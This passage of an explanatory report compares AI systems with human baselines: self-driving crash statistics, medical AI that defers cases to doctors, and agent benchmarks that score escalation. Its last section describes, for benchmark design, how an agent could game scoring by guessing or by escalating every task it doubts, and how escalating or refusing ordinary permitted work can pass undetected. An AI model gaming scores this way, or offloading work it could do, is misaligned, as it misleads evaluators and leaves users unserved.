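| Other main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
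| All, unmatched | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |
| All, on FSD's mix of roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.394 | 49% lower |

Matching on road type reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 49%. This is a much smaller correction than Goodall's for Autopilot, partly because drivers use FSD on a wider range of roads.

Tesla's reported safety advantage in Europe also shrinks when road types are matched. EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times safer. On FSD's mix of freeways and other roads, manual driving would have produced about 40 collisions in the same distance, which lowers the ratio to about 3.4. Because the FSD figure rests on only 12 collisions, it is subject to chance variation, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5.

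FSD's mix of roads also changes over time. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that the share of FSD miles driven on non-freeway roads rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%.

#### The miles that drivers take back

Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity, and that the associations it found don't establish cause. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they probably choose easier miles. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. The dangerous part of the drive then counts as manual. An article in the AI Incident Database raises the same problem with Autopilot and suggests that crashes after such handoffs may belong in Autopilot's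 total.

Handoffs like these affect FSD's rate far more than the manual rate, because the manual total covers 13 times as many miles. Suppose drivers took back 100 million miles from FSD, about 5% of its total, and those miles were ten times as dangerous as the average manual mile. They would include about 507 major collisions, which is only 4% of the manual total but more than the 382 FSD had in all. If FSD had driven those miles itself and crashed as often as people did, its advantage before matching for roads and hours would fall from 61% to about 10%.

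No published figure shows how many miles drivers take back or how dangerous those miles are, so the true effect could be much smaller. FSD's crash rate also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over. The data are therefore much stronger evidence about FSD and its driver together than about how FSD would drive alone.

#### Tesla's comparison with the average American driver

Tesla's largest claims compare FSD with the average American car. Koopman uses Tesla's figures of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 1.5 million for the US average, a ratio of 5.9. But a human-driven Tesla with active safety features goes about 5 million miles per major collision, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. Most of the claimed improvement comes from comparing new Teslas with cars that average more than 12 years old.

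Tesla estimates the US average from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, but it counts airbag deployments for its own cars. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that many towed-vehicle crashes are less severe, which makes the human rate look too high. They said Tesla could have used federal data on airbag crashes instead.

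The federal databases also didn't categorize roads the way Tesla did, so the company divided the US average between freeways and other roads using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. Its separate comparisons with American drivers on freeways and on other roads therefore aren't independent evidence about either road type.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles by the end of June 2026, with no human driver on board to take over when the driving got difficult. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of these miles, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. That works out to about 182 injury crashes over the full distance, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

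The difference is also 82% for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% for crashes that cause a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is less precise because it is based on about 3 crashes, against an expected 58. Waymo says there are still too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

#### Matching by location

Waymo's human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts for location using the method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), which divides each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculates the human crash rate in each, and weights that rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

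In data up to June 2024, adjusting the human injury-crash rate to match where Waymo drove raised it by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. Waymo drove more in busy commercial areas, while human driving was spread more evenly and included more residential streets. A comparison with the county average would therefore have understated Waymo's advantage.

Early on, using the city average would have biased the comparison the other way, making Waymo look safer than it was. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with fewer human crashes per mile than the city as a whole, so the adjustment lowered the human benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore recalculate the benchmark as the service area changes.

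#### Matching by time

Chen and colleagues could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while people drove 24.1% of theirs in those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human rate of injury crashes by 5% and of airbag crashes by 16%.

*Do time of day and day of week matter…* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's driving with people's, using newer traffic data to match location, hour and day of the week together. It covers 127 million Waymo miles in four counties up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends. People driving in Waymo's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on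 the severity of the crash.

Compared with this matched benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 88%. Most of that difference remains without the matching. Removing an adjustment that multiplied the benchmark crash rate by 1.41 to 1.71 would still leave Waymo with 69% to 75% fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

### Objections to Waymo's comparison

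#### Company authorship

Waymo employees wrote both matching studies and produce the company's safety statistics. None of the checklist's fifteen recommendations requires an independent author. But Waymo publishes its miles by area and a list of its crashes that outsiders can check against federal reports. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that they know of no other company that has released comparable data, and they call for independent oversight.

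Outsiders can recalculate the results with a different benchmark, but they still rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove. The comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

Insurance claims provide another useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo describes a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the research, which makes it less independent than the institute's comparison.

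#### Unreported human crashes

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

The national estimate may not fit every city, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But the result doesn't depend heavily on that estimate, because the airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82% difference. That comparison also answers the objection that robotaxis injure fewer people partly because they sometimes drive empty, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

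#### Impaired drivers

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has good local data on how many miles sober drivers drive. This answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less helpful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to ride home in one.

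By a rough calculation, if impaired drivers accounted for a third of human injury crashes but very few miles, other human drivers would have about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Impaired drivers would have to account for about 82% of the crashes for Waymo's rate to equal that of other human drivers.

The objection has more force late at night. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company article, reports that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same mix of miles. Of that reduction, 189 crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., but drunk driving probably explains less of the other 170.

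#### Equivalent trips

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent one with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). Waymo's benchmark covers all passenger vehicles in an area, including private cars, so even when matched by place and hour, it doesn't compare robotaxis specifically with human-driven taxis. Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers would be useful, but says public data on their crashes and miles don't exist.

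This leaves some doubt about the size of Waymo's advantage over professional drivers. To match Waymo, however, professional drivers would need to have about 82% fewer injury crashes than ordinary drivers on the same mix of streets.

#### Help from remote workers

Waymo's driverless miles include those on which a remote worker advised the car, and the company doesn't publish how often this happens. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the system's design. That is a good answer if the question is whether the service as a whole has fewer crashes than human drivers, because the 82% figure already reflects the crashes that remote workers helped prevent and any they helped cause.

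The comparison doesn't show how the cars would do without human help, though a stopped car whose request for help went unanswered might have blocked the road rather than crashed.

### Conditions the AI doesn't drive in

Reweighting can't measure how safe the AI is in conditions it avoids. The AI drives no miles there, so those conditions get zero weight in the matched human rate. The comparison is then fair only for the miles the AI drives.

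Bad weather is harder to exclude from the comparison. Chen and colleagues note that Waymo doesn't operate in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds. The human benchmark still includes crashes in that weather, because nobody has measured how many miles people drive in it.

The effect on Waymo's figures is probably small. Suppose people drive 2% of their miles in severe weather and crash three times as often per mile in those conditions. Including those miles raises the human crash rate by 4%, so an apparent advantage of 82% would fall to about 81% if they were excluded.

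The effect on a whole city could be larger. Suppose an AI took over every fair-weather mile and had 82% fewer crashes than people in those conditions, while people still drove the 2% of miles in severe weather. Total crashes would fall by 77%. About a quarter of the remaining crashes would happen in severe weather, up from 6%, even though people were driving no worse there than before.

A company can also make its comparison with human drivers look better by no longer driving in conditions where it has had problems. Suppose a fleet drives a quarter of its miles on freeways, where people have 1 crash per million miles, and the rest on streets, where people have 4. The fleet has 2 on both, so it is worse than people on freeways and better on streets. Its overall rate is 38% below the matched human rate of 3.25. If it stops driving on freeways, its own rate stays at 2, but the matched human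 rate rises to 4, so the fleet's rate is now 50% below it. Both percentages are correct, but the larger one doesn't reflect any improvement in the driving software.

Waymo's 82% figure doesn't have this problem, because the comparison was limited to surface streets. For the same reason, the November 2026 suspension of Waymo's freeway rides doesn't affect the figure, even though driving errors prompted the suspension. Waymo had said it had too few freeway miles for a separate statistical comparison.

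Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have already calculated separate freeway and street crash rates for human drivers in urban areas of Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. There aren't yet enough driverless freeway miles for a comparison, and the suspension has stopped Waymo from adding more.

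## Medical studies and trials that follow the deferred patients

When an AI hands a patient to a doctor, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can often show whether the patient had the disease. Medical researchers can then count both the AI's and the doctors' errors, on the cases the AI deferred as well as those it decided itself. By contrast, when a test driver takes over from a self-driving car, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

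Medical studies usually split errors into two kinds, missed disease and false alarms. Missed disease lowers a test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags. False alarms lower its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

### Images the AI can't read

The simplest deferral in medicine happens when an image is too poor to judge. Results usually go in a table with two rows, for positive and negative tests, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. An unreadable image fits in neither row, so researchers have often left those patients out and reported accuracy only for patients with readable images.

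A three-by-two table adds a row for inconclusive results to the usual two-by-two table of test results against disease. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, used it to reanalyse 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, covering 2,298 patients. They counted an inconclusive scan as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not, a rule they call "intention to diagnose". Sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of diseased patients counted as missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. Their other figures imply that false alarms roughly doubled, from about 11% to 21% of patients without the disease.

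Intention to diagnose counts every withheld case as an error, which gives the upper bound on the error rate the test would have if it answered every case. The true rate is probably lower, since even a guess is sometimes right, and simulations have confirmed that the method understates accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* still recommends the method as a conservative choice. The method's main advantage is that developers can't improve a test's score by making it decline more patients.

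#### A trial of automated eye screening

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which looks for damage to the retina caused by diabetes. After this trial, IDx-DR became the first AI the US Food and Drug Administration allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. Staff at ten primary-care offices took the photographs for the AI, while expert photographers took separate, more detailed images for a specialist reading centre. The table covers the 852 patients for whom the centre reached a verdict.

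| IDx-DR's result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality insufficient | 10 | 23 |
| All | 208 | 644 |

Without the third row, sensitivity is 173 out of 198, or 87.4%, and specificity is 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. Under intention to diagnose, they fall to 83.2% and 86.3%. The trial's target for sensitivity was 85%, so whether the AI reached it depends on how one counts ten patients. Abràmoff and colleagues reported the unreadable images as a third main result, alongside sensitivity and specificity.

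The right figure for a clinic depends on what it does with the 33 patients whose images were unreadable. If the clinic sends them all to an eye specialist who misses nothing, screening finds 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88.0%, but leads to 23 unnecessary appointments. If the clinic sends them home, screening finds 83.2%.

Another 40 patients had no result from the reading centre. As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the AI was wrong about all of them, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. Nearly half of the patients missing from the main analysis for either reason had a cloudy lens or one that staff couldn't grade, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis.

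The trial didn't have doctors examine the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues instead cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, but those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison isn't condition-matched. Developers still test such systems against reading centres. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies with more than 1,200 patients.

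#### Rejected images in Thailand

Google developed an AI for the same disease. Researchers tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but all were good enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses who were using the system in eleven Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They found that the image quality the AI required conflicted with the conditions in which the nurses worked.

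Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. In its trial, IDx-DR failed on only 4% of patients, but staff could retake the photographs up to five times, and nearly a quarter of the patients needed drops to widen their pupils.

Patients in Thailand whose images the AI rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the AI rejects the images of 20 and flags 90% of the other 80, which is 72 patients. If the specialist misses nobody, the total found is 82 when half of the 20 make the trip and 92 when they all do. The AI's sensitivity on readable images is 90% in both cases.

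A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, referred 31.5% of 7,651 Thai patients, for ungradable images as well as for disease or poor eyesight. Regional specialists also read every image as a precaution, so their accuracy could be compared with the AI's on the same patients. The AI found 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases and the specialists found 84.8%, with almost the same specificity.

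#### Deferrals caused by doubt

Retaking a blurred photograph may fix it, but retaking a clear one won't help if the AI is unsure how to classify it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a proposal to put "valid" inconclusive results, like the clear photograph, in the three-by-two table and "invalid" ones, like the blurred photograph, in a separate table.

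Analysing results by intention to diagnose can make a large difference when an AI defers uncertain cases. The breast-ultrasound model that Nazarov and colleagues tested deferred 44 cancers and classified the other 221 itself. It recognised 175 of those 221, a sensitivity of 79.2%. Counting the 44 deferred cancers as misses lowers sensitivity to 66.0%. If doctors recognised all 44, the model and doctors together would find 82.6% of the cancers.

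Researchers have begun to apply the rule to chatbots. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, from September 2026, tested ChatGPT on 300 growths in or near the ovaries and counted its inconclusive answers as errors. The human examiners in the comparison had classified every growth, so leaving out the inconclusive answers would have removed cases from ChatGPT's score that the examiners had to decide.

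### Misses that nobody looks for

A disease that the AI misses may leave no record, unlike a deferral. Doctors usually do a biopsy when a test looks suspicious and send other patients home. If researchers calculate accuracy only from the patients who had biopsies, they leave out most of the misses, a problem known as verification bias.

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 500, including 80 with cancer, and clears the other 9,500, including 20 with cancer. If doctors biopsy only the people it flagged, they find 80 cancers, and the AI appears to have missed none.

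Suppose they also examine 950 of the cleared people, chosen at random, and find 2 cancers. Counting only the people they examined gives a sensitivity of 80 out of 82, or 97.6%. But each of the 950 represents ten cleared people, so the 2 cancers represent 20, and the corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The standard correction, named after the statisticians Begg and Greenes, uses this reweighting. It works if the recorded information explains who gets examined. It can fail if doctors follow up some cleared patients because of a worry they didn't write down.

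The effect can be as large in practice. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* analysed a test in which doctors draw cells from a breast lump with a thin needle. The test's sensitivity appeared to be 97.0% when inconclusive results were left out. Correcting for verification bias reduced that to 86.3%, and counting the inconclusive results as errors instead reduced it to 84.8%. Either change alone raised the estimated share of cancers missed from one in 33 to about one in seven.

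Breast-screening programmes can't do biopsies on thousands of women with normal scans, so they wait to see which women are later diagnosed with cancer. A cancer diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening round is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan and others grew later, so their number overstates how many the readers could have caught. Researchers can still use it to compare two ways of reading scans fairly if they follow the women in each group for the same time.

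### Doctors and AI on the same stored scans

Researchers can run an AI on old scans whose outcomes are known and compare its decisions with those radiologists made at the time. Two influential studies did this for breast screening in 2022. Their software is now old, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but their design is unusually good at separating the cases the AI decided itself from those it deferred to radiologists.

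#### Decision referral in Germany

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested software from the German company Vara, which funded the study. The AI scores each scan for suspicion. It classes scans with very low scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. The results below come from two screening sites whose scans the developers hadn't used, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans.

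| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI, with uncertain scans referred to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

In the referral version, the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of scans and flagged a small number as highly suspicious, leaving a little over a third for the radiologist.

The totals also show how the AI compared with radiologists on the scans it kept. The simulation used the radiologist's original decision for referred scans, so the first and third rows can differ only on the kept scans. On those, the AI caught more cancers than the radiologist had, by 2.6 for every 100 cancers in the full set, and raised about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

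The second and third rows differ only on the referred scans, because the cut-off the AI uses when it works alone lies between the two it uses for referral. If the AI had decided those scans too, it would have caught 5.2 fewer of every 100 cancers than the radiologist and raised about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The AI was therefore better than a radiologist on nearly two-thirds of the scans and worse on the rest.

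Leibig and colleagues also tried other cut-offs. When the AI cleared 73.8% of scans and flagged fewer as suspicious, the gain in sensitivity disappeared, though specificity rose to 95.9%.

These figures leave out any cancer that the screening programme didn't find at the time. Two radiologists read each scan in Germany, so their combined sensitivity is 100% by definition. If both missed a cancer, the figures count neither a miss by the AI as an error nor a detection as a success.

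#### CoDoC in Britain

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tests CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use an existing diagnostic AI's answer or defer to a clinician. CoDoC takes the AI's score and estimates, from past cases with similar scores, which of the two is more likely to be right. The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a breast cancer confirmed within 39 months of the scan. That period is long enough to include interval cancers, which are found between screenings, and most of those found at the next three-yearly screening.

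| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring about 34% of scans to the first radiologist | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring about 15% of scans to the first radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to that process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

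The same subtraction shows how the AI compared with the first radiologist on the scans CoDoC did not defer. When CoDoC deferred 34% of scans, the AI caught about 41 more cancers than the radiologist but raised about 250 more false alarms. When CoDoC deferred 15%, the AI caught about 7 more cancers and raised about 940 fewer false alarms.

A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% in the German study and 62.7% in the British one. The readers and scans differed, but much of the gap probably comes from which cancers the researchers counted. The British figure includes cancers that no one caught at the time, some of which may not have been visible yet. The same AI would look far more sensitive if it were tested only on the German kind of data than if it were tested on the British kind.

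Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no way of deferring based on the AI's confidence could have made a significant improvement.

#### A larger advantage on fewer patients

Even a comparison on the same cases depends on coverage. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) studied antibiotic choice using data that showed how each available drug would have worked for every patient. The researchers could therefore score the algorithm's choice even when the doctor had prescribed something else.

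When the algorithm deferred 45% of patients, its rate of ineffective prescriptions for the rest was 2.0 percentage points below the doctors' rate for the same patients. When it deferred 85%, the gap grew to 3.1 points. But it was then choosing for only 15% of patients instead of 55%, so the benefit averaged over all patients fell from 1.1 points to about 0.5.

#### Chest X-rays

The studies of autonomous chest X-ray reporting that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed used a similar design, in which software picked out normal images and researchers checked them against a reference reading. The British software, which deferred 85% of images, wrongly cleared 13 of 583. Judging that rate also requires knowing how radiologists would do on those 583 images in ordinary work, because the software is better only if they would have overlooked something in more than 13 of them.

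The rate at which clinicians disagree with an AI doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) found that radiologists using a chest X-ray aid disagreed with it in 6.5% of cases. The radiologist, the aid or both were presumably wrong in most of those cases, but the rate doesn't show which, and it leaves out cases where both made the same mistake.

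#### Recent systems

Recent studies still often don't measure the doctors' accuracy. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that sorts notes about bone and joint problems in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The AI classified 71.5% of 5,000 records correctly, and 84.4% of the 72.3% it kept. These figures imply that it would have misclassified 62% of the records it deferred, compared with 15.6% of those it kept, so it was deferring the right ones. But the study had no clinicians classify the same notes, so nobody can tell whether the AI's error rate on the records it kept is better or worse than theirs.

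*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better than the AI at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of liver scarring, while the AI was better at recognising the early stages. A system that divided the scans between them reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

Systems with the same accuracy score can also defer very different shares of patients. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two ways of deferring patients with possible fluid around the lungs. Both reached the same score, but one deferred 36% of patients and the other 69%.

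### Screening trials

Researchers have to put the AI into a working screening service to see what happens when radiologists know that it has already looked at a scan, because stored scans can't show this.

#### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The study used a later version of the Vara software, which tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and displayed a warning if a radiologist dismissed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged as normal.

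The radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. These were 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. To find them, the radiologists called back 3,067 women for more tests. That is about 67 women without cancer for each cancer found, compared with about six across the whole study.

The 45 cancers are the minimum number that the AI missed. The other 259,000 women whose scans it tagged as normal had no further tests, so any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would not yet have been found. Knowing about the tag may also have made some radiologists less thorough. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged scans in the group read with AI support and 0.23 in the group read without it. This difference is weak evidence because it is based on only 20 and 25 cancers and the groups weren't randomly assigned.

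PRAIM let radiologists choose whether to open each scan in the AI-supported viewer, which distorted the comparison between reading with and without AI. Some radiologists used the viewer to get through the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. The AI-supported group therefore had easier cases and fewer cancers to find. Before any correction, radiologists using AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and those working without it found 6.0.

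The researchers had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists read the scans and on whether the AI had tagged the scans as normal. The detection rates became 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Before the reweighting, selection had made the AI-supported service look worse.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. This calculation removes the 20 cancers that radiologists found in normal-tagged scans in the AI-supported group. If the radiologists would have found cancers in those scans at the other group's higher rate, the calculation should remove about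 36, which is still only 2% of the cancers in the AI-supported group.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that fewer dangerous cancers were missed. Of the extra cancers detected, about one per 1,000 women, 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do harm. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Interval cancers would be better evidence, but they take two to three years to appear, so the 2025 results don't include them.

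#### MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a service in which AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest, so the AI replaced a second reader on most scans but never cleared a woman on its own. According to Eisemann and colleagues, early results showed that the AI-supported service detected about 20% more cancers and had a recall rate of 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for double reading.

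Follow-up results published in 2026, covering about 106,000 women, added the interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more. But the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, which couldn't be seen from the detection rate alone.

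Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, applied both methods to the same women's scans, so differences between groups of women can't explain its results. One radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

At least one radiologist read each scan in all three studies, so they test screening services that use AI rather than AI alone. PRAIM's estimate for unread scans is calculated from what radiologists found. A trial of AI clearing scans on its own would have to leave the cleared scans unread by radiologists in one group and compare interval cancers between groups.

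### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI questions the patient and refers uncertain cases to a physician. Under the plan announced at the start, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handled that class without review.

Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure measures agreement on a different task from renewing prescriptions. A renewal can go wrong in ways that urgent-care cases don't test, for example if the patient needs a blood test before continuing the drug.

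The planned review of renewals is more relevant, but 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no mistakes in it, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After the review ends, a wrong renewal may be discovered only if it harms the patient or a pharmacist notices it, which is verification bias again. Physicians could avoid this bias by checking a random sample of later renewals.

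Utah would also need to count the referrals and record what physicians did with them. If the AI referred half of all requests and physicians renewed nearly all of those prescriptions unchanged, it would be cautious but save less work than one would expect from its total number of renewals. If physicians changed many of the referred prescriptions, the AI would be picking out the right patients to refer.

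### What paired studies and trials can each measure

Paired studies need far fewer patients than trials because they assess the AI and the doctor on the same patients. CoDoC's British test found significant differences with 414 cancers, while MASAI's result for interval cancers remained uncertain with 106,000 women. Researchers can also rerun a paired study with a different cut-off in an afternoon, whereas a trial tests only the cut-off its designers chose. A trial's error rates also reflect the combined work of the AI and the radiologists.

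But a paired study relies on assumptions about how people will behave. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every warning about a suspicious scan. In PRAIM, which used a later version of the system in practice, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Follow-up should show how many women also had cancer when radiologists rejected the warning.

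PRAIM can provide some of both kinds of evidence because its software stored a result for every woman, including those whose radiologists never opened the AI-supported viewer. As interval cancers appear, researchers can look up whether the AI had tagged each woman's scan as normal, flagged it as highly suspicious or left it to the radiologists.

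## Agent benchmarks that score escalation, and their human baselines

Most AI agent benchmarks report a single score, the share of tasks the agent completed. An agent that escalates a task to a human has neither completed it nor made a mistake, so benchmark designers have to decide how to score escalations.

### Three scores for the same agent

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60, gets 10 wrong and escalates 30. It was right to escalate 12 of the 30, for example because a customer wanted a refund that only a manager can approve. It should have handled the other 18 itself.

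The agent scores 60% if escalation counts as failure, 85.7% (60 out of 70) if the designers drop escalated tasks, and 72% if correct escalations count as successes.

An agent can exploit these conventions in different ways. When an escalation scores zero, guessing instead can raise the score but never lower it. If a guesser attempts the 30 tasks the original agent escalated and solves 6, it gets credit for 6 more tasks. When escalated tasks drop out of the score, an agent can raise its score by escalating any task it doubts it can solve. A cautious agent that attempts only the 20 tasks it is surest of, solves them all and escalates the other 80 scores 100%.

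| | Original agent | Guesser | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60 | 66 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 34 | 0 |
| Escalated (rightly) | 30 (12) | 0 | 80 (12) |
| Score if escalation is failure | 60% | 66% | 20% |
| Score if escalated tasks are dropped | 85.7% | 66% | 100% |
| Score if right escalations are successes | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Crediting correct escalations is the hardest of the three to exploit, but designers must decide in advance which tasks need a person, and the test must check that the agent escalated them. If the check is loose, an agent can pass those tasks without understanding them.

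Researchers can avoid choosing a convention by publishing a risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) reports one for AI systems that check scientific claims. Agent benchmarks rarely include one and usually build one of the conventions into the score.

### The transfer tool in tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of customer-service agents. An AI model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy, tools for reading and changing a database, and a tool that transfers the customer to a human. Under the policy, the agent should transfer only requests that it can't handle with its own tools.

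To pass, an agent must leave the database in a state that exactly matches the answer key, and its messages must contain any information the customer needed. Transferring a customer doesn't change the database, so a transfer should fail if the task required a change, and pass if it required neither a change nor any information.

This nearly gives credit for correct escalations, but the scorer can't distinguish a transfer from a refusal. Suppose a customer wants to add a passenger to an existing booking. The airline's policy forbids this, and even a human agent can't help, so the agent should refuse. If it transfers the customer instead, it wastes an employee's time, but the database is still correct. Now suppose a customer wants to cancel a trip after taking the first flight. The policy requires a transfer, but an agent that simply refuses also leaves the database correct.

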